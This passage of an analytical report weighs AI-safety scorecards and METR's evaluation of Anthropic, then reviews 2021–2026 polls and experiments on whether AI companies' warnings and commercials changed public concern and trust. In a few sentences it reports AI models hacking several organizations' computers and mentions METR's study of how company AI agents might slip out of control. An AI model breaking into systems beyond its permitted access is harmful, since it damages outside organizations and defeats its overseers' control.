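| Has AI doubled Anthropic's rate of progress? | Not graded | Probably about doubled by October | Threshold met, based mainly on what the company expects |

The three sources agree most closely on the most serious question, which is how ready Anthropic is for much more powerful models. An expert panel that read public documents, evaluators who read private ones, and Anthropic's own lawyers all had a poor opinion of its readiness. Their opinions aren't fully independent, since all depend on what Anthropic reveals. But the lawyers and evaluators had very different reasons for looking, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

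The scorecards and METR disagree most on openness. Anthropic publishes more than its competitors, so a scorecard that compares companies should reward it. METR instead compared what Anthropic published with what Anthropic knew, and by that standard the public was missing most of the important evidence.

The scorecards don't fully agree with each other. OpenAI scored highest on the White House promises in 2025 but came second to Anthropic in the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, probably because the two scorecards measured different things. The White House promises were modest, and a company could satisfy most of them by publishing something on each subject. The safety index also includes experts' opinions of how good a company's plans are.

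Outsiders know much less about the other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of how AI agents inside companies might slip out of control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study, but xAI and Microsoft did not. xAI has some of the worst scores in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and no outside evaluator has published anything about it comparable to METR's work on Anthropic. Most of the detailed criticism in this section is about Anthropic because it gave outsiders access, so the smaller amount of criticism of other companies doesn't show that they are safer.

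## What surveys and experiments show about the audience

Surveys and experiments can help show whether the companies' commercials and warnings changed anyone's mind.

A poll records what people think at the time. If fear of AI rises after a year of warnings, the warnings may be the cause, but so may layoffs, bad advice from a chatbot or a new data center nearby. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a message, so the groups differ only by chance and by what they saw. A large enough difference in their answers is good evidence that the message caused it.

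### Concern about AI since 2021

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed on June 22–28, 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

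| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came in the eight months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2021 survey used a longer question, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), but the wording has stayed the same since 2022 and so can't explain the jump.

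Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023 despite large changes in some age groups. Concern among adults under 30 rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell 12 points between 2023 and 2026. Estimates for age groups are less precise than the overall figure, which has a margin of error of 1.8 points, but both changes are probably too large to be due to chance.

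Poll results about jobs vary widely with the question asked. The first survey in Anthropic's series, the Anthropic Public Record, covered nearly 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, according to results published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about jobs in two ways (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The questions in the table are paraphrased.

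| Survey | Dates | People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 2026 | 3,488 | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | 71% fewer |
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | 51,993 | Which of these harms concern you personally, and how much? | 64% worried about job loss |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 1,320 | What impact will AI have on employment over the next 10 years? | 58% negative |
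| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 1,330 | How worried are you about losing your job or hours to AI? | 29% worried |

The 29% is low partly because 30% of the people in that survey weren't working. Among the rest, about 41% were worried. Even so, many people evidently expect AI to eliminate jobs but not their own. A company could accurately quote Pew's figure to show public alarm or Annenberg's to play it down.

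### Trust, pace and regulation

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30, found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none, while 24% had some or a lot. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts.

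Trusting a company's leaders to some extent is different from trusting the company to make decisions about AI, so the two figures, 15% and then 24% less than a year later, don't show that trust rose.

Quinnipiac also found that 86% of people would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. "Safety standards" are easy to support in a poll, and support would probably be lower if the question mentioned higher prices. But other pollsters have found much the same. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. People most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. Navigator is a progressive project, but most Republicans in its poll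 also wanted more regulation.

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before its makers called for a slowdown in September. Pew Research Center found that 63% held this view in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, just after Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN, and found 64% (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

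The two polls' figures show almost no change since February, but they aren't quite comparable, because 16% of people in Pew's poll said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's gave an opinion. Excluding the unsure people raises Pew's figure to 75%, and the comparison then shows a fall of about 10 points. Neither comparison shows any sign that the companies' calls persuaded more people that AI was moving too fast.

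CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

### When an AI company runs the survey

YouGov did the fieldwork for the Anthropic Public Record, so Anthropic didn't pick who answered. But Anthropic decided which results to publish and what counted as "worried". People rated each harm on a five-point scale, and the company included anyone who chose at least the second point, "somewhat worried". The 64% worried about job loss therefore combines people who were mildly uneasy with people who were terrified. The same is true of the 56% who feared cognitive dependency, or relying on AI so much that you can no longer think for yourself.

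The very large sample allows comparisons between states, but it doesn't remove these problems. The national margin of error of only 0.6 points reflects random sampling error, not the effect of the choice of questions. The sample's size also can't make up for the people an online panel misses, such as those who avoid the internet.

A company's survey is most believable when the results are bad for the company. Anthropic reported that people trusted AI companies less than any other institution it asked about. It also reported that 47% of respondents chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm as one of the three best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, more than chose any other measure.

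Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Using AI may make people less afraid of it, which would be convenient for Anthropic, but people who are relaxed about AI are also more likely to start using it. Anthropic acknowledged many possible explanations. Pew's results also count against a simple version of the first explanation, since most adults under 30 use chatbots and their concern has risen the most.

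The published results combine all AI companies, so they can't show whether people trust Anthropic more than OpenAI, which would be the most useful comparison for judging a campaign about trust. Anthropic finished the survey seven months before its July commercial and plans to run the survey again. A later round could show whether opinion had changed, but Anthropic would have to separate the effect of the commercial from the effect of its models breaking into other organizations' computers.

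In August 2026 Anthropic also compared the public's expectations of AI with those of its own employees. The samples were 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work.

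This is some evidence that Anthropic's forecasts reflect what people there believe. The staff presumably knew their employer was asking, and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work for an AI company. But 91% is very high, and employees have a good idea of what the models can do.

In both of the survey's groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. A campaign that convinced the public that AI would become as capable as Anthropic's staff expect might well make people more afraid for their jobs. But the link is only a correlation, and nobody has tested whether changing people's expectations changes their fears.

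### Experiments with warnings

The best experiment on warnings tested the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The studies ran between February and June 2024, the first and third in the US and the second split between the US and Britain.

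The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how serious they would be, depending on the study.

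Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range, which is modest but not trivial for five headlines.

The results on distraction were less clear. In the second study, the existential headlines led people to rate immediate harms as 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold.

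The larger third study found a slight increase of 0.11 points instead. The published figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the second study's, though a small distraction effect is still possible. In the first study, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

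Hoes concluded cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiment measured people's answers after a single reading, and they might have forgotten the headlines by the next day. It also can't show the effect on legislators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects research funding and regulators' attention. Shoker's complaint was partly about such priorities.

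Longer exposure may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about existential risk. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject changed their minds the most. But the survey had no comparison group, and the audience wasn't typical of the public, since they had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already 50%.

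None of these studies used a message from an AI company. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) came closest to testing safety claims. Participants imagined working at a technology company whose best model had come to have experiences of its own, and said how much they supported the project. The researchers varied whether it had safeguards. This differs from a company claiming safeguards in an advertisement, because viewers also have to decide whether to believe the company.

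### Prizes, ad tests and replies on X

None of these experiments used a real AI advertisement. The festival jury and marketing experts who praised Anthropic's 2026 commercials didn't measure how viewers responded, and OpenAI hasn't published how it measures users' trust.

Companies that test advertisements typically ask a panel of viewers whether they liked the commercial, remember the brand and would consider buying the product. Their answers would be better evidence than a prize, but they wouldn't measure trust. A viewer could laugh at the personal trainer in Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial, remember the name Claude, and still assume that Claude will have ads within a few years.

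Replies on X are worse evidence of what viewers think than an ad test. People reply only if they use X, see the post and care enough to answer, and X's software influences who sees it. Suppose a million people watch a clip and 20% of them dislike it. If 5% of those who dislike it reply, but only 0.1% of everyone else does, there will be 10,000 hostile replies and 800 others, so about 93% of the replies will be hostile even though only 20% of viewers disliked the clip.

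Coxon's resignation thread had a huge number of views, but one person can account for several, and viewing a thread doesn't mean agreeing with it. The replies to Anthropic's July film show some of the objections people have, such as the one about the cemetery, but not how many people share them.

### Did the warnings turn people against AI?

Some critics and executives think the companies have frightened their customers. In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) blamed "fearmongering" and out-of-touch outbursts for alienating much of the public. Mark Zuckerberg complained in an essay that the talk from many AI developers was "so filled with doom" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*).

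The idea is plausible, because Hoes and Gilardi showed that even a few headlines can make people think AI is more dangerous. The big rise in Pew's poll is consistent with it, but the poll can't separate the possible causes. Pew ran the earlier survey two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the later one in summer 2023, about two months after the extinction statement. Those eight months also included most people's first experience of a capable chatbot, and arguments about cheating in schools and machines replacing writers.

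The years since then fit the theory less well. Executives' warnings became more frequent and more specific, but overall concern hardly moved. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Between the two polls, AI models hacked several organizations and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

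Annenberg's survey is especially useful because it interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, in late winter and early summer. The share of all respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could easily be chance. Opposition to building data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, which is almost certainly not chance. Safety warnings probably don't explain that increase, since they are rarely about data centers, and Meta has advertised the benefits of its own data centers.

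People's fears also differ from the warnings about extinction. In Anthropic's survey, people worried more about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, although 73% were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival.

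The theory has better support for warnings about jobs. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in August 2024 to 73% in June 2026. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level office jobs between those surveys, and young people had the most reason to worry about it. But the job market had also become harder for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, so they may have learned about the problem independently of his forecast.

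An experiment could separate these explanations fairly well. Researchers could show one group Amodei's forecast, a second an executive's warning about extinction, a third the same warning from a university scientist, a fourth a news report about layoffs, and a fifth something unrelated. Everyone would answer Pew's question immediately afterward and again a month later. The researchers could add questions from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which asked people about loss of control, job losses and how well safety testing works.

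To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points by the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 4,300 people per group, or roughly 22,000 in all. It would still not measure the effect of hearing warnings for years. A cheaper first step would be to check whether the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's second study made people dislike AI. They asked participants how they felt about AI and have published their data.

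### Did the warnings win trust?

Polls about the whole industry can't settle the opposite claim, that warnings make a company look honest and responsible. Trust in AI companies is so low that the warnings clearly haven't made the public trust the industry, but it might have been even lower without them. Anthropic, for example, could also have gained trust at its competitors' expense while the average stayed near 15%.

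*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulating AI, so companies have little reason to expect that earning trust will reduce demand for regulation. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to support regulation. If these findings reflect cause and effect, a frightening commercial that also made people trust Anthropic would probably increase support for regulation, which is what Anthropic says it wants.

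The timing of Annenberg's summer survey almost made it a natural experiment on the July film. Annenberg interviewed half of the sample on June 16–28 and the other half on July 7–19, around when the film first aired. But each half has a margin of error of about five points, so only a gap of about seven points or more would be clearly larger than sampling error. Very few commercials change national opinion that much, and the survey had no question about trust in Anthropic.

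Streaming services can already show a commercial to some households and not others. To test a commercial properly, Anthropic could choose the households at random and have an outside pollster ask both groups how much they trust Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. If a fifth of the people in the chosen group saw the commercial and it raised their trust in Anthropic by five points, the group's average would rise by one point. Detecting a rise from 15% to 16% would take about 21,000 people per group, or 42,000 in total, which is fewer than in the survey Anthropic has already paid for.

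The pollster should also tell a random half of each group about the July hacking incidents before asking about trust. This would test whether safety advertising protects a company's reputation after an accident or makes the damage worse, as Pan Am's experience suggests it might. Anthropic would need to agree in advance to publish the results, because otherwise it would have an incentive to release only the favorable ones.
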